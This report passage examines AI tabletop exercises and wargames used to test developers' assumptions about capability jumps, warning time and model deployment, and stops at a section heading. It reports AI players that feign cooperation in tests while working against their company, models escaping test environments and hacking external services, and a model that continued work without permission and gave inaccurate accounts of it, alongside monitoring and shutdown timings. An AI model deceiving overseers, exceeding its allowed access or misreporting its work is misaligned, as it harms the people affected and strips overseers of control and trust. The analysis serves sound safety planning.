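Avin and colleagues hold the debrief as soon as play stops, when each player still knows only their own side of events. The facilitator reveals the hidden facts, and the players judge how well they served their role's goals and say what surprised them. They also record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions, which helps expose gaps in the facilitator's knowledge. In the password game, this is when the head of research admits to keeping a copy, and the others can work out which log would have shown it. If the chief executive speaks first and calls the session a success, the others may keep their doubts to themselves, so the facilitator would do better to start with the most junior person in the room.

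RAND's facilitators end by asking players to reassess what they did in the first turn. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it.

A dedicated notetaker records RAND's sessions and listens for the issues that players struggled with, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wished somebody had written. The notes include needs that players implied as well as those they stated. Analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and write an after-action report. Because the notes focus on what players lacked, the report is bound to list things to build or prepare. If the notetaker instead counted how often players ignored an existing rule, the same conversation could lead to a quite different report. For the password game, the most useful record is probably a timeline showing when each manager heard about the supplier's call,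 what that manager knew by then, and when somebody with authority gave an order. The company can compare those times with the ones its plan assumes.

### Three formats in detail

*Intelligence Rising* has the most elaborate rules of the published AI exercises. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each team commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. A company therefore has to decide whether to hold back a model without knowing whether its rival will. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, which can be almost anything from a new regulation to espionage, so a government that uses both on trade has none left for AI safety. The teams also have a budget and separate scores for hard (military), soft (diplomatic) and cyber power.

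Separately from its policy actions, each team allocates research effort on a technology tree, a chart of AI technologies in which progress on earlier ones unlocks later ones. In the 2020 version, teams had a limited supply of AI "talent", rolled one die for each unit they put into a project, and could do the research openly or in secret. Dice rolls also help determine whether an advanced system turns out to be safe.

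Rules like these set the pace of progress before play begins. Suppose a project succeeds if any of its dice shows a six. A team that commits three units of talent, and so rolls three dice, has a 42 per cent chance of success (1 − (5/6)³), and one that commits six has a 67 per cent chance. If the designer lets a five count as well, the team with three dice has a 70 per cent chance. The tree matters even more for an exercise about capability jumps. Because no team can skip a stage, the largest possible jump is the largest step the designer has drawn between one box and the next, unless the facilitator adds a bigger one as an inject.

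Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a shortened version takes about three hours, and attempts to make it even shorter have failed. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people in online games tend to lose interest or answer their emails. The team developed the online version during 2020 and returned to playing in person only in 2022, so players in the earlier games may have been less attentive.

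The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the host institutions, says the game's players have included successive groups of AI doctoral students and people at leading AI laboratories. Sessions usually have four to twelve players. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, sessions are recorded through surveys before and after play, observation during play, and the facilitator's assessment. For the published lessons from the 43 games, a specialist in eliciting expert judgement instead questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what decision-makers need to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. The lessons are therefore based on three people's considered experience of a game meant mainly to teach its players.

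The AI Futures Project's exercise moves in much smaller steps. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from one host, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. The game starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee and write code as well as the company's best engineers. The roles are the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain.

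In this exercise a player decides the AIs' goals and can have them cooperate in every test while working against the company elsewhere. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, an AI system is mostly something that a team owns, and in RAND's scenario a script determines what the rogue agents do. In some sessions the player draws the AIs' goals from a set that includes both harmless and dangerous ones, so the other players cannot assume that the AIs are treacherous. Having a person play the AIs is the most direct way to test a developer's belief that it controls its own model, and the separate seats for leadership and the safety team let the two disagree. But the AIs can be only as cunning as the person playing them, which may make a very capable system look easier to contain than it would be. And because the game opens after a breakthrough, it cannot show how the company would notice one coming.

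*Infinite Potential* simulates a meeting of the principals committee of the US National Security Council, which brings together the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Ten to sixteen players act as these officials, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The exercise takes two hours. RAND kept it short so it could repeat the same scenario with many groups.

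It ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months from spring 2025, making small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely. The third group had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth had eleven officials and no analysts. A concern that came up in both groups is more convincing because it can't have come from the habits of a single profession. However, four runs are too few to show whether differences between the groups were due to the players, the changes to the scenario or chance.

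| | *Intelligence Rising* | AI Futures Project's exercise | *Infinite Potential* (Robot Insurgency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four to five hours | Three to four hours | Two hours |
| Roles | Two governments and two AI companies | US government, an AI company's leaders and safety team, China, press and public, the AIs | Members of a US National Security Council committee |
| Simulated time per turn | One or two years in the early role-plays | One to three months | Two meetings, a week apart |
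| Adjudication | Facilitator, with rules, scores and dice | Facilitator, with dice when the outcome is uncertain | None; the second turn follows a script |
| Record kept | Surveys, observation, facilitators' assessments | No set form; some players publish accounts | Notetakers, then an after-action report across runs |

A developer choosing among these should look first at the length of a turn. The company in the earlier example had six weeks between noticing that a threshold was near and crossing it. If each turn covers a year, those six weeks can fall within a single turn, and the players learn that the threshold was close only after the model has passed it. With monthly turns, they get one or two chances to react. RAND's week between meetings would suit this example best, although a developer would need more than two turns and someone to adjudicate them.

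Organizers have less choice over the length of the session, because senior people have little time. D. Scott Phoenix previewed *The Endgame* with about 40 players before presenting it to AI executives at a conference. The players took roles such as OpenAI, Anthropic, venture capital and the Chinese government, and the game lasted only three rounds. One player wrote in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that the concept was extremely interesting but the game was too lightweight, because the audience and the time available limited what Phoenix could do.

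### Language models as players and referees

It took nearly four years to play 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, mainly because every game needs a room full of people and a skilled facilitator. Language models could in principle play hundreds of games overnight. In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, has a program called Snow Globe that uses language models for wargames in which players may attempt anything. The organisers write a persona into a model's instructions, such as a cautious strategist or a former foreign leader whose habits they have taken from Wikipedia, and the model describes what that person would do. Models can also write injects in response to the players' moves, judge the results, or advise human players, and in a fully automated game they do all the playing and judging.

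*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an account of work with the CIA, describes an April 2025 game in which six people each worked with an AI assistant on an invented geopolitical crisis. The assistants had contrasting personas, including a Pacifist and an Aggressor. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so presumably only four players answered the survey. Their answers suggest that players found the assistants useful, but do not show whether the assistants improved anyone's decisions.

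The larger potential benefit of automating the games is that they can be repeated many times, though Brennan and colleagues do not say how many they have run. Suppose that human managers leave the dangerous model running in two out of four password games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate among managers like them would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. If a language model playing the managers makes the same choice in 200 out of 400 automated games, the interval narrows to between 45 and 55 per cent. But that interval describes how often a language model with those instructions makes the choice, and more runs would not show how often human managers would make it.

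The George Mason game tested how closely a language model's choices resemble those of the people it stands in for. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against the NATO attachés. Its instructions listed Russian priorities, weighted institutions such as the foreign and defence ministries, and told it to settle on one national decision each turn. They also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged how plausible the play was.

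The model played the opponent well. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. The attachés split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument, which is the kind of division a good human opponent tries to produce.

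But the experts found the model's Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never took a disproportionate or emotional step, and raised the pressure in measured stages almost regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe says this was probably because the penalty rewarded caution and because language models tend to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers, given the text they learn from. The instructions also described Russia as a set of institutions and included nothing on how its president takes risks or responds to humiliation. When NATO used force, for example, they added only 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight, too little to change how the model played. One game cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

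Brennan and colleagues observed something similar in a smaller model, Mistral 7B, which often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. All of these models are old, and newer ones may stay in character better, but a better model would not make up for instructions that leave out pride or panic. This matters most to a developer when the model plays a rival company, because a rival that always weighs its options calmly may agree to a joint delay that a real chief executive, angry about losing the lead, would refuse.

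The two projects differ on whether language models' tendency to make up plausible but false details is useful in a wargame. Brennan and colleagues count it as a benefit, because a player has to improvise and a referee has to produce outcomes nobody planned. Their game used fictional countries, where a made-up detail can't contradict anything real. The George Mason game was set in the real Arctic, and the model offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also cited a maritime safety convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zone. The gamemaster had been checking for obvious errors and still let both through. A developer's exercise resembles the Arctic game because it depends on the company's actual contracts, access rules and computer systems, so an invented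 contract clause can send the whole session in the wrong direction.

Using a language model as the referee is riskier than using it as a player, because its errors then become facts for everyone in the game. Contrary Research ran an AI race game in which five teams privately submitted their decisions and an AI game master processed them together and narrated the results. The outcome depends on how the model rates each team's strategy, though the rules say it depends on the strategy's quality, with no dice and no luck. A model biased towards reasonable behaviour may let it succeed more often than it would in reality. With dice, someone at least has to state a probability, which players can challenge. *Rehearsing the Future*, written by the builders of a single-player exercise, asks whether it is responsible to let AI do the scoring at all, and whether one person playing against software can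 show how a group behaves. It suggests combining digital tools with in-person sessions.

For the password game, it would be sensible to run the script through a language model a few dozen times before the managers arrive. Automated players will quickly find an inject that makes no sense or a rule that lets someone win on the first turn, and it matters little here whether they behave like people. The managers should still decide whether to switch off the model in the game, because they would have to make that decision in reality.

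## Testing assumptions about sudden capability gains

A developer that tests its models on a schedule assumes that it tests often enough, and sets its alarm far enough below each capability threshold, to finish the safeguards in time. Whether it is right depends on how fast models improve. The earlier examples used points on an invented test. A common measure for real models is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do.

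A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

### Telling a jump from a trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that growth was about 20 per cent faster from 2023 onwards. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

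Whether a new model counts as a jump depends on which of these trends a company was relying on. In METR's January table, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. Six months later, the best models reached about 12 hours, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. If horizons double every seven months, they should have reached about six and a half hours by then, so 12 hours was nearly twice the expected figure. If they double every 89 days, they should have reached almost 15 hours, so the new models were slightly behind. METR has since lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, but the conclusion still depends on which trend is used.

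Those six months would have looked like a jump to a company that planned its schedule in early 2025 and never revised it, but not to one that updated its trend every quarter. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's post about its original results, fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 brings forward the date when AI can do month-long tasks by about two and a half years. Before an exercise, the organisers should therefore ask the managers to write down the doubling time they are planning on. Otherwise, the managers can decide after seeing the test result that they expected it all along.

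A leap on one benchmark may also be much smaller elsewhere. Models' horizons are roughly five times shorter if they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and models do much worse on messy tasks, which are less structured than those in METR's main set. In April 2026, METR published early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode, on which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a program of 16,000 lines. That is far longer than the 12-hour horizon of two months earlier, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks. An agent that rewrites an existing program can presumably compare its copy with the original as it goes, which is impossible in most office work. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt even these estimates.

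A narrow leap could still be dangerous. An attempt to break into a computer network either works or fails, so it is more like a well-defined coding task than like running a department. If models leap ahead only on tasks with a clear test of success, the leap could well include some of the abilities that safety frameworks are meant to guard against.

### How much warning a company gets

The earlier margin calculation added a fixed number of points each month. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the calculation changes. Suppose a model's ability doubles every *D* days and the threshold is *m* times its current level. After *t* days, the ability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*). It reaches the threshold when that factor equals *m*, which gives

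warning time = *D* × log₂(*m*)

If the threshold is *m* times the model's current ability, and that ability doubles every *D* days, the warning time is *D* × log₂(*m*) days, where log₂(*m*) is the number of doublings left. If a jump multiplies the model's ability by *j*, the threshold is only *m*/*j* times the new level, and the warning time falls to *D* × log₂(*m*/*j*) days.

If capability doubles every 122 days, or about four months, a model will take two doublings, or 244 days, to reach a threshold at four times the current level. A company that needs 150 days to build safeguards will finish with 94 days to spare. But if a new model is twice as capable as the last one, only one doubling remains, so the company has 122 days and will finish the safeguards 28 days late. The table repeats the calculation for the slower and faster trends.

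| Doubling time | Warning time without a jump | Warning time after a twofold jump | Safeguards ready (150 days) | Largest jump the company can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 days (seven months) | 426 days | 213 days | 63 days early | 2.5 times |
| 122 days | 244 days | 122 days | 28 days late | 1.7 times |
| 89 days | 178 days | 89 days | 61 days late | 1.2 times |

A twofold jump in capability always shortens the time available by one doubling time, which is fewer days when progress is fast. But a company in a fast-moving field also has fewer days to spare. If capability doubles every 89 days, even a model 30 per cent better than expected, which few managers would call a jump, would leave too little time.

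The table also assumes that the company knows its model's level on the day it starts counting. If it tests every *I* days and needs *B* days to build the safeguards, the threshold has to be at least *j* × 2^((*I* + *B*)/*D*) times the alarm level. With tests 90 days apart and a doubling time of 122 days, that comes to 3.9 without a jump and 7.8 with a twofold one. With a doubling time of 89 days, the company would have to set its alarm at about a thirteenth of the threshold to have the safeguards ready in time despite the same jump. It would then often start building safeguards long before it needed them, which uses money and engineers' time. Managers may be tempted to raise the alarm level after a year or two without a jump.

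All these figures are illustrative. Frameworks define their thresholds by what a model could help someone do, such as making a weapon, and those abilities may not double on the same schedule as software tasks. Software time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives the reason, which is that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. If a model scores 16 hours and its real horizon is 32, the company has lost one doubling time of warning, just as it would after a twofold jump, even though its models have not changed. An exercise can give the managers a range instead of a single score to test which end they plan for.

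### Turning the calculation into injects

The simplest inject is a surprise test result. The testers announce that the new model has doubled its score on one benchmark and has not improved on a messier one, and that a third benchmark is still unfinished. The managers can reasonably disagree about what this means, but on the middle line of the table the company is already 28 days late, and every day of argument adds another. The notetaker should record how long the managers discuss whether the jump is real before somebody orders work on the safeguards to start. If the managers wait for the third benchmark, the organisers can find out afterwards whether the plan required them to wait or they preferred to.

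A second inject challenges the company's assumption about what should trigger a test. An engineer has given last year's model a way to keep notes between sessions and has set 20 copies to check one another's work. Together they now do twice as well as the model did in its official test, though nobody has trained a new model. METR's 2025 paper lists better use of tools among the causes of longer time horizons, so a gain of this kind is plausible. If the company tests only new models, its schedule doesn't require anyone to retest the old one. The managers may also have told customers and regulators that the old model is safe, based on a test without the new tools.

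The organisers can also have a rival make the leap. The company's own models then stay on trend and its planned warning time is unchanged, but its managers may no longer be willing to use all of it. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used a similar inject. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis involving AI. In the second turn, they learned of an equally capable rival model that anyone could download. Giving a developer's managers the same news would show whether they still care about their safeguards when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere for free.

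The hardest gain to notice comes from AI that speeds up AI research, because the doubling time shrinks without any single result standing out. Suppose the first of the two doublings takes the expected 122 days, and the resulting models help the researchers work twice as fast. The second doubling then takes 61 days, so the company has 183 days instead of 244 to finish its safeguards. It can still finish with 33 days to spare, but a modest jump on top of this would make it late. To simulate this in an exercise, the facilitator can shorten the time between test results from one turn to the next without announcing it. A good signpost is the number of days between doublings, which the company could chart as routinely as the scores.

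Gruetzemacher and colleagues list rapid, transformative change in AI capabilities among the lessons of the game *Intelligence Rising*. The game's designers set how quickly its technologies can develop, so this lesson is weak evidence that real progress will be sudden. Such games are more useful for studying what people do after a capability jump, and two exercises have looked at this from a government's point of view.

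### RAND's Cyber Surprise

Cyber Surprise is one of five scenarios that RAND used in 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the scenario, describes six sessions held in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials played the US president's crisis advisers, in the same committee format as Robot Insurgency. RAND designs each scenario so that players have to respond to an acute crisis and also work out what it implies about the progress of AI.

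In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse and write software and fix its vulnerabilities. The United States starts to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks as the system patches them at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Crippling cyberattacks also hit Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. China may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

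The players were very willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for using the remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation. Yet they had no reliable information about what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. They repeatedly asked for playbooks on protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies.

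After its leap, China's first visible move was to repair its own software, which would usually count as defensive. The players treated it as a threat because it gave them a deadline for acting, which the organisers had written into the scenario. They might have been more patient if American access had stayed open. The six sessions therefore show that experienced people may escalate when a rival's jump comes with a deadline, but they cannot show how often real jumps will come with one.

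Time pressure also mattered in an earlier scenario in the same series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who had all read the same scenario gave different advice depending on how long they thought the government had to respond to the development of AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A developer's heads of research and security could likewise look at the same test result and disagree by months about the warning time, so the facilitator should ask each manager for an estimate before the discussion begins.

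No AI company had a seat on the committee in Cyber Surprise, but the sessions are still relevant to a developer's planning. Officials who don't know how good American models are will ask their developers, probably within hours. A company that last tested its models ten weeks ago will have to guess or give an outdated answer. After its games about economic disruption, RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate the leading systems themselves instead of relying on what companies report. A developer should also consider that it could be a target of the sabotage and theft that interested the players. If its own model leaps ahead, a foreign government might reason as they did, and the company would need its strongest defences against theft when it had had the least time to build them.

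### Players' reports from the AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins after a sudden capability gain and assumes that more will follow. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance tells its players that progress accelerates from the starting point in January 2028. One player, who wrote about two sessions with different versions of the scenario, says the game starts about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. Each turn covers one to three months, so players have three to nine turns to change the outcome.

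In the first session, the American government was competent and much more worried about AI than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, while the American government and the companies behaved as people expect them to. Nothing China could offer would persuade the United States to give up its lead, and the AIs won easily. The exercise's organisers thought China could have bargained harder and earlier, though the late start gave it little time.

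Each version was played only once, so the difference could be due to the players, but it does fit the warning-time calculation. In the first session, the players won by slowing progress, which lengthens the doubling time. A safety team can't slow progress by itself if its rivals carry on, so a developer that expects to gain time after a jump is also making an assumption about what governments will do.

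In the second session, the American companies' safety tests also failed to reveal that the AI was seeking power. The companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided anyway because it had some ethical constraints. The AIs gained influence mostly by persuasion, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. If the companies had set a threshold at superhuman persuasion, they would have overestimated their warning time. The player doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the game, where a person decides what the AIs attempt. Even so, participants in any exercise could usefully ask whether the danger might begin well below the threshold, since setting a threshold too high by a factor of two loses as much warning as a twofold jump.

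### Simulated work with future models

METR has tried a different kind of exercise, with no crisis and no adversary. Three of its staff, a manager and two researchers, spent two hours pretending to do their normal jobs with much more capable AI. Kwa, who designed and ran the game, gave them imaginary AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, which METR expected to exist in 12 to 18 months. The rest of the world still had the technology of February 2026.

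This future is on the current trend. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, or one every 90 to 135 days over 12 to 18 months. The players, though, experienced a seventeenfold jump, because they got the new AI all at once and still had their old habits.

Kwa specified an AI that worked twice as fast as the fastest version of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. On tasks with a clear test of success, it completed half of those that would take a person 200 hours and 80 per cent of those that would take 40. On vaguer tasks, Kwa decided how well it did. The AI wrote as well as a new METR employee if given the background. The players first chose their goals, then played two simulated days in half-day turns. Each turn began with a five-minute staff meeting, then everyone spent ten minutes recording in a shared spreadsheet, hour by hour, what they and their AI agents were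 doing. They spent the last 35 minutes discussing what had happened.

Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times faster than they could with the AI of February 2026, finishing one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated the figure and that it would vary between teams. He also calculates that if a seventeenfold longer horizon makes people three times faster, speed grows roughly as the horizon to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon would make work about 1.3 times faster. If people were five times faster, the exponent would be 0.57 and each doubling would speed up work about 1.5 times. Both figures come from one game at an organisation that evaluates AI, so they only roughly indicate how much AI would speed up the research that produces new models.

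The players' descriptions of the work are more informative than the estimate. Agents carried out ideas as soon as somebody had them, so the researchers spent their time understanding results or, on harder tasks, checking them. By the second simulated day, one researcher was fully occupied with following what his colleagues' agents had built. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on well-defined tasks that the researchers had to line up before going home. One player, Tom Cunningham, compared his role to that of a professor who runs a laboratory and mostly comments on other people's work. He thought junior staff, who know less about the field, would struggle to contribute.

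Steps that nobody could speed up took most of the time. Kwa sketched a future METR project on whether several AIs could work together to sabotage research. It would take about 42 days, including only about eight hours of work by agents, with the rest spent on running experiments, human judgement and waiting. In his timeline, METR waits ten days for access to a company's unreleased model, and the company later takes 14 days to review the findings. Cunningham suggested that agents could predict reviewers' comments and survey results, so that researchers could improve a draft before sending it out.

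One reader of Kwa's account asked how a gamemaster can tell which tasks a 200-hour AI could do, and suspected that checking its work would take up much of the gain on tasks with no clear test of success. Both criticisms are fair. The agents were imaginary, so the players never had to find a real error in their work. A team could partly test the concern about checking by planting mistakes in some of the imaginary results and counting how many the players notice.

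METR's game bears on the warning-time calculation's assumption that safeguards take as long to build after a jump as before it. A company with a model twice as good can use it to help build the safeguards. How much this helps depends on which steps take up the 150 days. If 90 of them are engineering and the new model makes engineers three times faster, the engineering takes 30 days and the total falls to 90, which meets the company's 122-day deadline. But if only 30 days are engineering and 120 are outside testing, review and approval, the total falls only to 130 days, which is still late. A threefold gain is also generous, since Kwa's formula would give only about 1.3 times for a twofold jump. At that rate, the company in the first case would need about 129 days and would miss the deadline too.

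A developer could find out which case it is in by running Kwa's game with the people who build its safeguards. They would pretend to have the stronger model, start on the day of the surprise result, and try to have everything ready within 122 simulated days. Half-day turns would be too slow, so the facilitator would need to make each turn cover a week or two. The facilitator should also limit what the players can use the new model for, because a company just surprised by a model's abilities has not yet tested whether it can trust that model to build its defences.

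## Testing assumptions about deployment

A developer whose safeguards are late can still prevent harm by withholding the model until they are ready. A plan that relies on this assumes that the danger begins at public release, that the developer will delay the release if necessary, that a rival's release will not change its decision, and that it can withdraw a released model that proves dangerous. An exercise should test each assumption separately, since a developer that always delays release when it should can still lose control of a model during internal testing.

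### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model. Safeguards that take effect at release could not have prevented the attack.

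In the password scenario, engineers started using a new model before its tests were complete. The obvious remedy, keeping the model with the testers until they finished, would not have helped OpenAI, because its models escaped from a test. Testing may even be the riskiest time before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of a model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. A test of hacking ability therefore has the least restrained version of a model try to break into computers, and the company relies on the test environment to keep it away from real ones.

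The framework only partly protects this period. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing something its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. The managers in the password game would have to decide whether use by 300 engineers counts as large-scale. Use by a handful of testers probably does not, so the main protection in that case is the security controls that OpenAI requires during development.

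OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Before July, the company focused its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but did not monitor all other runs in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain strength. This adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models, so a company short of chips would be tempted to cut the monitoring.

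These changes did not fix every problem. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was of that kind, the pause came about two hours late.

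OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That figure excludes the time people take to give the order, which a tabletop exercise can measure. The organisers should start the exercise in the middle of an evaluation, before anyone has mentioned a release date, and give the managers an alert. A notetaker should record how long the managers take to stop the run and what objections are raised.

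The facilitator should not promise the players that the test environment is secure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. But UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that on 23 October, three weeks after the company resumed training with extra protections, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

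### Will the company wait?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed games of the role-play *Intelligence Rising* and report that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all games. Many players knew about the dangers, and in at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. But groups from AI companies played only four of the games, so the finding mostly reflects how people outside these companies think they behave.

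The company teams had usually neglected safety long before that final choice. They told governments that safety was important while spending most of their research effort on more capable AI. When the most advanced AI came within reach, they rushed to do the missing safety work or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. The few agreements to slow down were fragile. When the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, at least one usually chose not to.

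The rules of the game may explain part of this. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any of them fails. Suppose three teams each have an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, and delaying would raise a team's chance to 95 per cent. If nobody delays, all three systems are safe 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). If one team delays, the figure rises to 61 per cent, and if all three do, it rises to 86 per cent. A team that waits alone gives up its chance of winning for a fairly small gain in everyone's safety. It also has no later turn to catch up, whereas a real company usually does.

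Real developers did hold back in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. For 11 days after the September escape, it did not train or evaluate its most capable models or run them with tools. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and had given inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

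Anthropic also slowed down. It had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also declined to release Claude Mythos to the public and offered it only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

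The pauses are weak evidence against the finding from the game. Most of them followed a breach or an escape, when the company had just learned that its controls did not work. *Intelligence Rising* includes "concerns", which are harms from AI applications, and a safety roll at the end, but neither has a company discover in mid-race that its own unreleased model has attacked somebody. The companies also paused training and testing, while the players had to decide about deployment. The August pauses did not lead to a long delay either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about four weeks after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced that the model had reached that level. The release may not have broken any rule, since OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime.

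OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company held back a planned product on the basis of its own tests. OpenAI says a different model escaped in September, but news of the decision came eight days after that escape, when the company was under pressure to show restraint. OpenAI also gave up less by waiting than the players would have. GPT-6 Astra was already available, so the company could forgo an upgrade and stay in the market, and customers would not have liked a model that misreported its own work.

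The events of 2026 therefore show that developers sometimes delay. They do not show that a developer would hold back its most valuable model yet with a rival close behind and no recent accident, which is closer to the situation the players faced. The game cannot settle this either, because its result is what three facilitators concluded from a role-play. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

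A developer can test how much its willingness to delay a release depends on a recent accident. The organisers give two groups of managers a scenario with the same unfinished safeguards and release date, but tell only one group that a model escaped from a test last month. If only that group delays, the company's promise to wait for safeguards is much weaker than it looks. As with the estimates of warning time, each manager should decide privately before the discussion starts.

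Managers can also avoid a delay without refusing one, by deciding that the model has not reached the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has argued that its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The notetaker should therefore record who questions the test result, and whether they do so before or after hearing what a delay would cost.

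### Taking a model back

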